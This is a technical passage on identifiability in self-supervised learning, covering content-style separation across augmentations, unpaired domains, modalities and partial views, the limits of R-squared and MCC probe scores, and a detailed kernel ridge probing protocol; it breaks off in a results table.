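*Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to recover styles one at a time. Suppose the augmentations are a colour change and a rotation. The method makes pairs that differ in both settings, pairs that share the colour setting, and pairs that share the rotation setting. Each kind of pair trains its own embedding space. Embeddings in the content space must match across pairs that share only content, and embeddings in the colour space must match across pairs that share content and colour.

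The colour space could meet that requirement by copying the content. The method prevents this by maximising the joint entropy of all the spaces, since a duplicated coordinate adds no spread. The practical loss has a second entropy term for the content space alone, which stops content from scattering across the other spaces.

Their theorem adds two assumptions to those of the content theorems. Content and the augmented styles must be mutually independent, and each style space must correspond to a single variable. The content space then block-identifies content, and each style code is an invertible function of its own style variable. In the proof, alignment limits the colour code to a function of content and colour. Maximum entropy makes the code statistically independent of content, and a lemma for one-dimensional variables removes the remaining functional dependence on content. The rotation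 example shows why this last step fails for a two-dimensional style, such as hue and saturation changed by one filter.

Augmentation can create the required independence. If a filter replaces every object's hue with a random one, hue no longer depends on height, even if tall objects were originally red. A filter that only shifts the hue slightly leaves the dependence in place. Eastwood and colleagues consider the second case arguably the most realistic and think style recovery is infeasible there. They conjecture that the codes would instead capture the part of each style that content does not determine, like u in the example above.

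Eastwood and colleagues use R² to test only content isolation, with a single embedding space. On coloured images of simple shapes, the content score was 1.0 throughout. With the standard loss, the style score was 0.75 under weak augmentations and 0.38 under strong ones. Raising the weight on alignment until the views almost agreed lowered these scores to 0.08 and 0.04. The same adjustment kept style out of oversized codes in their numerical simulation.

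They tested the version with several spaces on ImageNet photographs, whose true latent variables are unknown. One style space covered cropping and flipping, and another covered colour jitter, greyscale and blur. Each space therefore corresponded to more than one variable, so the theorem did not apply. The method improved average performance on 13 other tasks when classifiers used the final embedding. When they used the preceding layer, the method brought almost no gain, or a loss, but that layer still performed about 20 percentage points better than the final embedding. These results suggest that the final embedding retained more style, but they do not show that each space recovered its own style variables.

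### Domains without matched pairs

A domain is a collection of observations with its own distribution of styles, such as photographs of cats or of dogs. Content might be the animal's pose and style its breed. Without pairs of cat and dog photographs that show the same pose, a learner cannot align individual codes, so it can only require the content code to have the same distribution in every domain.

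This is a much weaker constraint than alignment. Suppose an object's width has percentile rank u, independent of its hue s. Hue is normal with mean 0 in both domains, with standard deviation 1 in one and 2 in the other. Define a code t by

u = t + ½ t(1 − t) sin s.

The average of sin s is zero in both domains, so t is uniform between 0 and 1 in both. But t depends on hue. An object of median width gets t ≈ 0.38 when s = π/2 and t ≈ 0.62 when s = −π/2. Since (t, s) preserves all the information in (u, s), a generator could reproduce both domains from (t, s). Matching distributions therefore does not guarantee a style-free content code.

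Theorems for unpaired domains exclude such codes by assuming domain variability, which *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) calls a standard condition. Under this assumption, any set of content-style combinations that restricts style in some way and has positive probability in every domain must have different probabilities in at least two domains.

As stated, the condition is too strong. In the example, the set "hue above zero" has probability one half in both domains. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that any finite collection of domains with continuous style distributions has a set with probability one half in all of them, so no such collection meets the condition. A content claim based on unpaired domains therefore needs direct evidence from a probe that predicts style from the content code.

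Recovering style requires a further assumption even if the content code is correct. The literature offers several.

The most demanding assumption is that all latent variables are independent of each other within each domain. Shrestha and Fu restate a theorem by Kong, Xie and their colleagues that uses this assumption to recover each style variable separately and content as a block. The theorem requires at least 2d_S + 1 domains, where d_S is the number of style variables, so two style variables require at least five domains. If the styles are normally distributed, for example, the mean and variance of each variable must change in enough different ways across domains.

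Shrestha and Fu assume only that the content block is independent of the style block, and they require the same of the learned blocks. Their theorem states that both blocks are then recovered up to invertible functions, with as few as two domains. In the proof, they infer from statistical independence that the style code does not depend on content at all. The rotation example shows that this inference can fail for two or more style variables. If the style distribution is round in both domains but twice as wide in one, the rotated code is independent of content in both. A domain with an elliptical style distribution would rule out this particular rotation, so the shapes of the style distributions matter as well as the number of domains.

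The correct sizes of the content and style codes may also be unknown. If the style code is too large, it can encode everything while the content code stays constant, which still satisfies both matching and independence. The proposed remedy is to minimise the number of active style coordinates. Without this penalty, varying the content code barely changed the pose in images from a model trained on animal faces. With it, the average perceptual distance between images with the same content and different styles was 0.50, compared with 0.16 for an earlier method. This distance measures how varied the styles are, but it does not test whether the style code is free of content.

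Another approach restricts which parts of an observation each latent variable influences. These influences are the entries of the mixing function's Jacobian, which is sparse when many of them are zero. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) assumes relative sparsity, in which style influences fewer features than content does. The paper argues that this suits language, where the main event shapes most of a sentence and tense or sentiment affects it locally. The assumption allows content and style to be dependent and to influence the same word. The content code is guaranteed to retain content without entangling it with style, and the paper uses this to generate counterfactual text. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, object that sparsity may fail in single-cell biology, where latent variables can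 influence many features at once. Their probe comparison does not include the sparse method.

### Perpendicular changes in the observation

Timilsina and colleagues replace statistical independence with a geometric condition called differential independence. A very small change to an object's content moves its picture in some direction in pixel space, and a very small change to its style moves the picture in another. The condition requires every content direction to be perpendicular to every style direction, at every point. Content and style can still be correlated, and every latent variable can influence every pixel.

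A three-pixel picture, x = (c, s₁, s₂), shows how this condition excludes the rotation. The content direction is (1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to both style directions. With the rotated code, changing ĉ while holding ŝ fixed also rotates the true style, so the picture moves along (1, θ′s₂, −θ′s₁), where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes with c. This direction is not perpendicular to the style directions, so enforcing the condition rules out the rotated code.

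The general argument assumes that the content code depends only on content. The chain rule then gives

∂x/∂c = (∂x/∂ŝ)(∂ŝ/∂c) + (∂x/∂ĉ)(∂ĉ/∂c).

The true and learned style directions span the same space, because style can now affect the picture only through ŝ. The left side is perpendicular to that space by assumption, and the last term is by training. The middle term lies in the space, so it must be zero. If the style directions are linearly independent, then ∂ŝ/∂c = 0, and ŝ is an invertible function of style alone. The argument holds for any number of style variables.

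The theorem for inexact orthogonality keeps the content guarantee and limits how much content enters the style code. If the true directions deviate from a right angle by at most ξ, then

‖∂ŝ/∂c‖ ≤ (sin ξ / σ) ‖∂x/∂c‖,

where σ is the smallest rate at which the picture moves when the style code changes. For a deviation of 5 degrees, σ = 1 and ‖∂x/∂c‖ = 2, the bound is about 0.17. The proof assumes that the learned generator is exactly orthogonal and still reproduces the data, which may not be possible if the true one is not orthogonal.

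With a renderer, a researcher can check the assumption by slightly changing one content variable and one style variable separately, subtracting the original image from each result, and taking the inner product of the two differences. The inner product depends on how the image is encoded. In a two-pixel image x = (c + s, c − s), changing c and s moves the image along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Doubling the first pixel's scale loses no information, but it turns these directions into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose inner product is 3, so the condition fails.

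Timilsina and colleagues tested the method on two domains of handwritten digits. The content was the digit's identity, and the style was the colour of the digit in one domain and of the background in the other. Each digit was more likely to appear with seven of the ten colours, so content and style were dependent. They trained linear probes to predict the digit's identity from the content code and the colour from the style code.

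| Method | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|
| Differential independence, without the orthogonality penalty | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Block independence | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Differential independence, with the penalty | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The penalty changed the style score a lot but the content score only a little, as the theory predicts. However, the paper reports no probes from the content code to colour or from the style code to digit identity. The scores therefore show that each code contains much of its intended information, but not that it excludes the other code's information. Digit identity is also discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous variables.

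The generated images offer some evidence on exclusion. On animal faces, the block-independence model produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard when the pose changed but the style code stayed fixed. The rotation example would cause this kind of change, but other faults could too. With the orthogonality penalty, the animal stayed the same in the examples shown.

### Two modalities

Pairs are available again when two different kinds of sensor record the same event, or when an image comes with a caption. The original content theorems assume that one mixing function generates both views. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, allow a different function for each modality:

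x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁), x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂).

Content and style behave as before. The new variables m₁ and m₂ each affect only one modality, as camera angle affects only a photograph and phrasing affects only a caption. m₁ and m₂ are independent of each other and of everything else.

Each modality has its own encoder, and training again combines alignment with entropy. By the theorem, both encoders block-identify c, although the earlier doubt about whether distant content values can share a code applies here too. At the exact optimum, the two codes are also equal for every pair. This allows a simple additional test, since a probe trained on image codes should then work on caption codes without retraining.

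In the simulations with independent variables, nonlinear probes scored at least 0.99 for content and 0.00 for both style and modality-specific variables. When content influenced style, the content score was 0.98 and the style score rose to 0.87, as expected when style is predictable from content. The score for modality-specific variables stayed at 0.00.

Daunhawer and colleagues then rendered images of coloured objects and generated captions for them. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position, so these were the content. Colour was a style variable because each caption named it using a palette chosen at random from three. The object's position also influenced its colour. Rotation, lighting position and background colour affected only the image, and the choice among five types of phrasing affected only the text.

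The codes captured shape and position well once they had three or four coordinates. Larger codes also contained colour, partly because colour depended on position and partly because the codes had spare dimensions. Codes of every size mostly excluded the image-specific variables. But a classifier could recover the type of phrasing from the text codes with 48 to 80 per cent accuracy, although the image contains no information about it. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete. A plausible mechanism is that a finite set of captions cannot fill a continuous space evenly, so encoding the phrasing helps to spread the codes out. When working with text, it is therefore safer to probe for caption-specific variables than to assume that the theorem excludes them.

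### Many partly overlapping views

With more than two views, what counts as content depends on which views one compares. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* allows the latent variables to be causally related and each view to depend on only some of them. Each view must be a smooth, invertible function of its variables, and this mixing function can differ between views. For any set of two or more views, the identified block consists of the latent variables that all views in the set share.

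Suppose a colour camera records an object's width w, height h and hue u. A second camera records the object's silhouette, which shows w, h and the camera's distance d. A scanner above the object records w, u and the brightness b of its lamp. If all five variables are independent, the ideal content codes are as follows.

| Views compared | Identified block | Ideal R² for w, h, u | Variables outside the block |
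|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera, silhouette | (w, h) | 1, 1, 0 | u, d |
| Colour camera, scanner | (w, u) | 1, 0, 1 | h, b |
| Silhouette, scanner | w | 1, 0, 0 | h, d, u, b |
| All three | w | 1, 0, 0 | h, u, d, b |

Hue is style in the first row and content in the second, so a hue score, high or low, is meaningless unless it is reported with the views the code had to match. Adding a view can only shrink the identified block or leave it unchanged. The block is a single variable in the last two rows, so recovery is component-wise.

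Training separate encoders for every comparison soon takes a lot of compute, since four views already have 11 subsets of two or more. The paper's second theorem uses one encoder per view and binary masks that select the coordinates for each comparison. The colour camera's encoder might output three numbers, with the mask (1, 1, 0) for comparison with the silhouette and (1, 0, 1) for the scanner. Both masks select the first number, so it must be a function of (w, h) and also of (w, u), which means it can depend only on w. The second number may still mix height with width.

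This version does not require the block sizes in advance, because it favours masks that select as many shared coordinates as possible. It also maximises the entropy of a further transformation of each code, rather than of the code itself, so that the code can have dependent coordinates. Evenly spread codes have independent coordinates, which would conflict with separating latent variables that depend on each other. Finding the best masks is a hard optimisation problem, and in practice one may have to supply or tune the block sizes.

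The paper also gives rules for combining identified blocks. For example, the intersection of two identified blocks is always identifiable, so we can recover w from (w, h) and (w, u) without comparing the silhouette and the scanner directly.

Removing one block from another requires the removed block to be independent of what remains, so obtaining h from (w, h) requires height to be independent of width. The paper states this rule for blocks of any size, but the rotation example shows that independence may not be enough when two style variables remain. A code that is independent of the removed block may still rotate the two variables by an angle that depends on that block. Independence is enough when only one variable remains, such as height here.

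Under the rule for unions, (w, h, u) is identifiable if w, h and u are mutually independent. Concatenating the two block codes preserves exactly this information without assuming independence, but it stores width twice. Independence is needed only to reduce the result to three coordinates.

The experiments support the intersection result. In simulations with four views and six independent latent variables, R² was close to 1 for the variables that the compared views shared and close to 0 for the others. In another experiment, with two images and a caption of each scene, a single training run reproduced the earlier results for image pairs and image-caption pairs, although the researchers supplied the correct masks.

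Separating individual variables was harder, and the trained encoders fell far short even where the theory guarantees component-wise recovery. On images of a robot arm, the method scored 0.42 on a disentanglement scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for an autoencoder-based method. On rendered objects, the scores were 0.30 and 0.09.

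## What an R-squared score near 1 does and does not establish

Researchers usually support a claim of block-identifiability with a content probe whose R-squared score is close to 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret such a score as evidence of a one-to-one mapping between code and content. In general, even a perfect score guarantees only one direction of that mapping, that the code determines the content, and a score of 0.99 guarantees less.

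### The score of an ideal probe

Suppose we had unlimited data and a probe that could represent any function. To minimise its squared error, the probe would predict the average content among all observations with the same code, E[c | ĉ]. Its score would be the population R-squared, which Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, define for a single variable as

R² = Var(E[c | ĉ]) / Var(c).

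The law of total variance splits the variance of content into a part that differs between codes and a part that remains among observations with the same code:

Var(c) = Var(E[c | ĉ]) + E[Var(c | ĉ)].

Dividing by Var(c) and rearranging gives

1 − R² = E[Var(c | ĉ)] / Var(c).

The right side is zero only if c has no variance left once the code is known. So R² equals 1 exactly when some function φ satisfies c = φ(ĉ) with probability one. The code then contains all the content, but an R² of 1 does not limit what else it contains.

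When the content has several variables, R-squared has to be 1 for each of them, because an average can hide the loss of one. A code that preserves four of five independent variables perfectly and loses the fifth entirely still averages 0.8.

Different faults can produce the same score below 1. Suppose an object's width is spread evenly over some range. A code that records only which tenth of the range the width falls in scores 0.99, because the variance within each tenth is one hundredth of the total. A code that records the width exactly, but returns the same constant for a random 1% of pictures, also scores 0.99.

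A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. If c is the width minus its average, c is distributed symmetrically around 0, and the code is c², then the best prediction of c is 0 for every code. R² is therefore 0, even though the code determines how far the width is from average, but not whether it is above or below.

Apart from sampling error, a fitted probe p cannot score higher than the ideal one. Its score is lower by E[(E[c | ĉ] − p(ĉ))²] / Var(c), the average squared gap between its predictions and the ideal ones, divided by the variance of the content. A high held-out score is therefore good evidence that the code contains the content, while a low score may result from a poor probe. Joshi and colleagues give an example with ten latent variables, one of which was a function of two others. A code that left out only this variable lost no information, but their nonlinear probe failed to reconstruct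 the variable, so the code scored lower.

### Regressing in both directions

For the rendered object with width c₁, height c₂ and hue s, the code (c₁, c₂, s) does not block-identify content because it includes hue. A probe that predicts content from this code still gets an R-squared of 1, because it needs only the first two coordinates.

The problem is visible in the reverse regression, which predicts each code coordinate from the true content. If hue is independent of shape, the three coordinates score 1, 1 and 0. If hue depended on shape, the last score would be higher, but it could reach 1 only if shape completely determined hue.

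By the same algebra as before, the reverse score equals 1 exactly when ĉ = h(c) for some function h. If both directions score 1, then φ(h(c)) = c, so h maps different contents to different codes. Population scores of 1 in both directions therefore establish block-identifiability, except for the smoothness that some definitions require. A longer code that only repeats content, such as (c₁, c₂, c₁²), also correctly scores 1 in both directions.

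The reverse regression needs no style labels, and it can detect style information that a style probe misses. If hue s is distributed symmetrically around zero, the code (c₁, c₂, s²) gets a style score of 0, because s² gives no information about the sign of s. In the reverse regression, the third coordinate scores 0, which shows that the code contains something other than content. Random noise in the code would show up in the same way.

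The reverse regression, which predicts the learned code from the content variables, needs a complete list of those variables. Suppose the brightness of the renderer's lamp varies from object to object but never between two views of the same object. Brightness is then content, and a correct code includes it. A researcher who leaves brightness out of the regression will get an R-squared below 1 and may wrongly blame the encoder.

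The reverse score also depends on how the code arranges its information. The code (c₁, c₂, c₁ + 0.1s) determines hue exactly, since s is ten times the difference between the third and first coordinates. If all three variables are independent with unit variance, the reverse scores are 1, 1 and 0.990, and their average of 0.997 gives little sign that the code contains hue. Decorrelating the code coordinates and rescaling them to equal variance before the regression lowers the average to 0.67. A forward style probe also detects the hue, with a score of 1.

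In practice, learned codes are commonly long, meaning they have more coordinates than there are latent variables. The experiments in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) used 25 coordinates for four latent variables in images of two balls, and tested affine recovery with R². The score was 0.78 when the latent variables were uniformly distributed. Even a score of 1 would not have shown what else the 25 coordinates contained. Joshi and colleagues later concluded that no single standard metric is reliable for every kind of long code.

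### When code and content have the same size

A perfect forward score is enough on its own if the code has exactly as many coordinates as there are content variables and the functions involved are smooth. Write the code as ĉ = k(c, s), and suppose a differentiable decoder φ recovers the content exactly:

c = φ(k(c, s)) for all c and s.

Differentiating both sides with respect to content, and then with respect to style, gives

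I = Dφ · ∂k/∂c and 0 = Dφ · ∂k/∂s,

where Dφ is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ and I is the identity matrix. Because code and content have the same size, Dφ is square, and the equation on the left makes it invertible. Multiplying the equation on the right by its inverse leaves ∂k/∂s = 0. If a path connects any two styles, the code does not depend on style at all. It is also an invertible function of content, because φ undoes it.

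Timilsina and colleagues use the chain rule similarly to study style codes, but they start from a content code whose derivative with respect to style is zero, which is the conclusion here.

The argument fails for the longer code (c₁, c₂, s) because Dφ has two rows and three columns. It maps the direction (0, 0, 1) to zero, so style can vary without affecting the decoded content.

If the encoder and decoder don't have to be smooth, one number can store two. For example, interleaving the digits of content c = 0.35 and style s = 0.24 gives the code 0.3254. A decoder can read the content from the digits in odd positions and the style from those in even positions, so this single coordinate gets an R-squared of 1 for both. The decoder is discontinuous, however. The codes 0.3099 and 0.3100 are almost equal, but they decode to contents of 0.39 and 0.30.

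Neural networks with kinked activations, such as leaky ReLU, are not differentiable everywhere, but they are continuous. If the decoding is exact at every point, continuity is enough to show that a small change in style leaves the code unchanged. For a fixed style, the codes of all contents fill an open region, by Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain. After a slight change in style, a content's code is still inside that region, and because decoding is exact, it must be the same code that the content had under the original style.

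### Scores just below 1

The equal-size argument requires a score of exactly 1, which no trained encoder reaches. Suppose content and style are independent normal variables with unit variance, and the code lets in a little style:

ĉ = c + 0.1s.

The variance of the code is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The variables are jointly normal, so the ideal probe is linear and its R² is the squared correlation. The content score is 1/1.01 = 0.990 and the style score is 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099. The reverse regression, from c to ĉ, also gives 0.990. These scores match the pattern that *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* describes for a successful encoder.

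Yet anyone who knows the content c can recover the style s exactly from ĉ, because s = 10(ĉ − c). The style score is low because the probe's only input is ĉ, which varies much more with c than with s. Detecting the leak requires a test that holds content fixed.

A leak of this size may not matter on the data that produced the score, but R² depends on the population as well as the code. In a second set of objects, where the standard deviation of content is a tenth as large, content and style each contribute a variance of 0.01 to the code, so both scores are 0.5. The same happens if content varies as before but the standard deviation of style is ten times as large. A researcher who trains an encoder on a broad range of shapes and applies it to nearly identical ones should therefore repeat the test on the narrower set.

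A nonlinear code can score near 1 on content and still contain almost all of the style. Suppose content c and style s are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the code is c rounded down to two decimals, plus 0.01s. An object with c = 0.374 and s = 0.6 then gets the code 0.376. The content score is 0.9999, and a sufficiently flexible probe can also score 1 on style by reading it from the later decimals. This encoder jumps at every hundredth, but a steep continuous function can come close to it. No threshold below 1 on the content score therefore rules out such a code.

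For linear probes, a high content score limits the style score. If the latent variables are uncorrelated, their linear scores add up to at most the number of code coordinates, because together the variables can explain no more than all of each coordinate's variance. In the simplest simulation of von Kügelgen and colleagues, with five code coordinates and five content variables, a linear probe scored 1.00 on content. Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most 0.025 for the five style variables together, or an average of 0.005 each. The linear style score of 0.00 therefore follows from the content score and is not separate evidence. The limit does not apply to the nonlinear probe, which gave a style score of 0.07.

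A learned code can have a high R² for one variable even when other variables are mixed into it. Yao and colleagues, who call R² "a metric for predictability, not for identifiability", showed this by simulating causally related variables and passing three of them through an invertible network. A well-trained code for the first variable had an R² of 0.998. When they deliberately mixed the other two hidden variables into this code, its R² fell only to 0.94. A clean code with a slightly weak probe could have the same R², so the score alone could not reveal the mixing. A conditional-independence test, which holds the other true variables fixed, detected both added variables in all 50 simulated data sets.

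### Mixing within the block

R² also does not depend on how a code arranges the content variables among its coordinates. If T is any invertible map, knowing Tĉ is the same as knowing ĉ, so E[c | Tĉ] = E[c | ĉ] and the population score does not change. This is appropriate for testing block-identifiability, since the definition allows any invertible h. Block-identifiability is enough for some applications. Yao and colleagues show, for instance, that when researchers adjust for several confounders in a causal analysis, the confounders can stay mixed together as long as the mixture is invertible.

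The same property makes the score useless for testing a component-wise claim. Smith gives the example of two independent variables rotated by 45 degrees. A probe given both coordinates can undo the rotation and still scores 1, but the absolute correlation between any single coordinate and any single variable falls to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Smith therefore reports R² for the whole block alongside the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each latent variable to one coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. Li and colleagues similarly use MCC to test component-wise recovery and R² to test recovery of the latent space as a whole.

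Mixing by T leaves the R-squared score exactly unchanged for the ideal probe and, if T is linear, for ordinary least squares with an intercept. Restricted probes, such as regularised or nearest-neighbour regressions, can give different scores after mixing.

The table shows the population scores for several codes when c₁, c₂ and s are independent standard normal variables. Each R² is an average over the predicted variables or coordinates, and MCC includes only matched pairs.

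| Code ĉ | Block-identifies content | R², code to content | R², content to code | R², code to style | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c₁, c₂) | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (c₁ − c₂, c₁ + c₂) | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (c₁ + c₁³, c₂) | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| (c₁, c₂, s) | no | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| (c₁, c₂, s²) | no | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| (c₁, c₂ + 0.1s) | no | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 0.998 |
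| (c₁) | no | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MCC can also mislead. It is 1 for the code that drops height, because it ignores unmatched variables, but only 0.93 for a code that recovers each variable separately and transforms one of them nonlinearly. (Rank correlations would correct the second fault.) It can also be high for a mixed code when the content variables are correlated. For the code (2c₁ + c₂, c₁ + 2c₂), MCC is 0.89 if width and height are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. Joshi and colleagues found this effect in theory and simulations, and they recommend R² for correlated variables. But R² cannot detect mixing, so neither score can confirm component-wise recovery when the variables are correlated.

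Smith's experiments show that one score can change without the other. Smith tested whether differences in augmentation strength between objects separate the content variables, using simple images of shapes. The target variables were horizontal position, vertical position and size, and the probe predicted each from the five nearest codes.

When every object had the same strengths, the average MCC over five runs was 0.84 and the block R² was 0.88. With moderate differences in strength, MCC rose to 0.93 while R² fell slightly to 0.85. The largest average correlation between a coordinate and a variable it was not matched to fell from 0.31 to 0.03. The encoder had kept about the same information but mixed the variables less. With the largest differences, MCC fell to 0.58 and R² to 0.39, so content was then missing as well as mixed.

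In a simulation with four content variables, MCC rose from 0.73 to 0.999 while R² stayed near 0.88, close to the highest score possible. The probe had to predict each object's average content from a code averaged over eight fluctuating views. The average content and the fluctuations in each view both had variance 1, so averaging over eight views left fluctuations with variance 1/8. Even the true content of the eight views could therefore score only about 1/(1 + 1/8) = 0.89. When the target is noisy in this way, a researcher should compare the code's score with the score the true content would get instead of with 1.

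MCC also needs a reference point. Smith compared the MCC of each run on the shape images with the MCCs of 2,000 random rotations of that run's code. A run passed if fewer than one per cent of the rotations scored as high. In a separate set of three runs with equal strengths, the average MCC was 0.80, but only one run passed. With varying strengths, all three runs passed. They also all passed after Smith removed one term from the training objective, although MCC was then only 0.45 and R² 0.44. A code can therefore be better aligned than almost all of its random rotations and still have lost much of the content.

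## Running the regression test step by step

Two people can report different R-squared scores for the same encoder, because the formula doesn't specify choices such as the sample size and the probe's settings. The numerical experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues is a good model to follow, because they report nearly every setting and the experiment took only about 5 to 10 hours on one graphics card.

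### Preparing the samples

The first step is to freeze the encoder, including any component that behaves differently during training, such as dropout, which switches off random units. Otherwise the same picture could get a different code each time. It also helps to decide in advance which training checkpoint to test, because someone who probes twenty checkpoints and reports the best will overstate the score.

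The next step is to draw new values of the latent variables, run them through the mixing function and the frozen encoder, and store each code with the content and style that produced it. One view per object is enough. If one view of an object is in the probe's training data and the other is in the held-out data, the probe can memorize the answer instead of predicting it, because the two views have identical content and nearly identical codes. Neighbouring video frames cause the same problem. Splitting the data by object or by video avoids it.

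The number of held-out samples limits the precision of the score. Joshi and colleagues mostly use 1,000 samples, which leaves 200 for scoring. If the variables are roughly normal, an R² of 0.5 then has a standard error of about 0.05. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drew 40,960 points for their evaluation and fitted the probe on 20,480 distinct points. With 20,480 held-out points, the standard error for the same R² is about 0.005.

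The next step after the split is to standardise every code coordinate and every latent variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training part alone, and the same values are then used to standardise the held-out part. The usual nonlinear probe measures distances between codes, so without this step a coordinate that ranges over hundreds would affect those distances far more than one that ranges between 0 and 1.

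Standardising each coordinate separately does not always suffice. The code (c₁, c₁ + 0.01c₂) contains an object's height c₂, but only in the tiny difference between its two coordinates, and a probe with a penalty on sharp changes may treat that difference as noise. Rotating the codes to their principal axes and rescaling each axis to unit variance brings the height out. (It also magnifies rounding errors, if those are all that an axis contains.)

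### The kernel ridge probe

Kernel ridge regression predicts a latent variable from a weighted sum over the training samples:

p(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(z, zᵢ), where k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²).

Here z is the code of a new observation and the zᵢ are the training codes. The kernel k is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The weights are

a = (K + αI)⁻¹ y,

where y lists the training values of the latent variable and K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training codes. These weights minimise the squared error on the training data plus α times a penalty on functions that vary sharply.

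The bandwidth setting γ determines how far a training sample's influence reaches. If the codes have five uncorrelated, standardised coordinates, the squared distance between two random codes averages 10. At γ = 0.01 the kernel value at that distance is 0.90, so nearly every training sample affects every prediction and the probe can only fit gently curving functions. At γ = 0.22 the value is 0.11, and at γ = 4.64 it is practically zero, so only close neighbours affect a prediction.

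A bandwidth can also be too narrow to be useful. Among 20,480 normally distributed codes, a code near the centre is about 0.25 from its nearest neighbour. At γ = 100, the kernel value even for that neighbour is 0.002. The probe then reproduces its training data almost perfectly but predicts a value close to 0 for nearly everything else. The formula has no constant term, so 0 is a sensible default only if standardising has set the latent variable's mean to 0.

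The penalty α controls how closely the probe fits values supported by only a few samples. At the code of an isolated training sample with value y, the prediction is y/(1 + α), which is half of y when α = 1 and almost all of it when α = 0.0001. If m samples share one code, the prediction is the average of their values multiplied by m/(m + α). With 99 samples and α = 1, that is 99 per cent of the average. A large penalty therefore smooths away both noise and any real detail where samples are sparse.

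Cross-validation chooses α and γ without using the held-out part. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divided the training samples into three groups, fitted the probe on two, scored it on the third, and rotated the groups. They tried α = 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001 with γ = 0.01, 0.22, 4.64 and 100, which makes 16 combinations and 48 fits. They call γ the "kernel variance", which would mean that larger values give wider kernels. Even if larger values give narrower kernels instead, the search covers about the same widths, because the four values are roughly each other's reciprocals. If the best combination lies at the edge of the grid, the grid should be wider.

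Each latent variable should have its own hyperparameter search, since a bandwidth that works for content may miss style information. Researchers usually hope for a low style score, and a badly tuned probe will produce one even when the representation encodes style, so the style probe needs at least as much tuning as the content probe.

The Gaussian kernel is universal, meaning that with enough data the probe can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But universality doesn't determine how much data is enough, and the memory needed for K grows with the square of the number of training samples. For 20,480 samples, K has 419 million entries and takes up about 3.4 gigabytes in double precision.

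### A score for every variable

Once the settings are fixed, the experimenter refits the probe on all the training data, predicts the latent variables for the held-out data, and computes R² separately for each variable. The table shows how averaging R² over five content variables can hide differences between them.

| Code | Scores for c₁ to c₅ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent variables kept, c₅ missing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
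| All five kept, each with added noise | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| c₅ missing, but its correlation with c₄ is 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

In the second row, the noise has a quarter of the variance of the content, so the R² for each variable is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The first two codes have the same average R², but the first cannot distinguish objects that differ only in c₅, while the second adds a little noise to every variable. A missing variable lowers the average less when there are more variables, so missing one out of twenty still leaves an average of 0.95.

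Pooling can hide a missing variable even more than averaging does. A pooled R² is 1 minus the total squared error over all variables divided by their total variance, so variables with a small variance barely affect the score. If the missing variable has variance 0.01 and the other four have variance 1 and are predicted perfectly, the pooled score is 1 − 0.01/4.01, or about 0.998. Standardising the latent variables first makes the pooled score the same as the average.

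Even a full list of scores can fail to reveal lost information when the content variables are correlated. Suppose width and height have a correlation of 0.9 and the code contains only their sum. A probe then scores 0.95 for both, although a wide, low object and a narrow, tall one can have the same code. A probe for the difference between width and height would score 0. So when content variables are correlated, it helps to add a second set of targets, made by decorrelating the true variables and rescaling them to equal variance.

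### The 2021 experiment as a reference run

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use five content and five style variables in their experiment, all normally distributed. In the simplest setting, all ten are independent with variance 1. The next setting uses random covariance matrices for content, style, and the changes in style between views, so that variables within each block depend on each other. The hardest setting also makes the mean of style a random linear function of content, a + Bc.

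The mixing function is a three-layer network that turns the ten latent variables into ten observed numbers, so the experiment involves no images. Its activations are leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.2 below zero. The weight matrices are square, with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and columns rescaled to length 1. A matrix that nearly flattens one direction would make the latent variables hard to recover. To avoid this, the researchers sampled 24,975 matrices and recorded the lowest condition number, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. They then redrew the network's weights until every matrix had a condition number at least that low. The resulting function is invertible and stretches its inputs more evenly than most random networks of this kind.

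The encoder is a seven-layer network with between 100 and 500 units in its hidden layers and five outputs, one for each content variable. Training ran for 300,000 steps with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0001. The loss was InfoNCE with batches of 6,144 pairs, negative squared distance as the similarity and a temperature of 1. The description of this encoder includes no limit on its outputs. If they had to stay between 0 and 1, such a high temperature could favour clustered codes. Without a limit, the encoder can spread its content codes arbitrarily far apart, because perfectly matched codes still agree after rescaling.

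The table gives the mean and standard deviation of R² over three random seeds. The first column is the probability that each style variable changes between the views.

| Chance of change | Dependence within blocks | Style depends on content | Content, kernel ridge | Style, kernel ridge | Content, linear | Style, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
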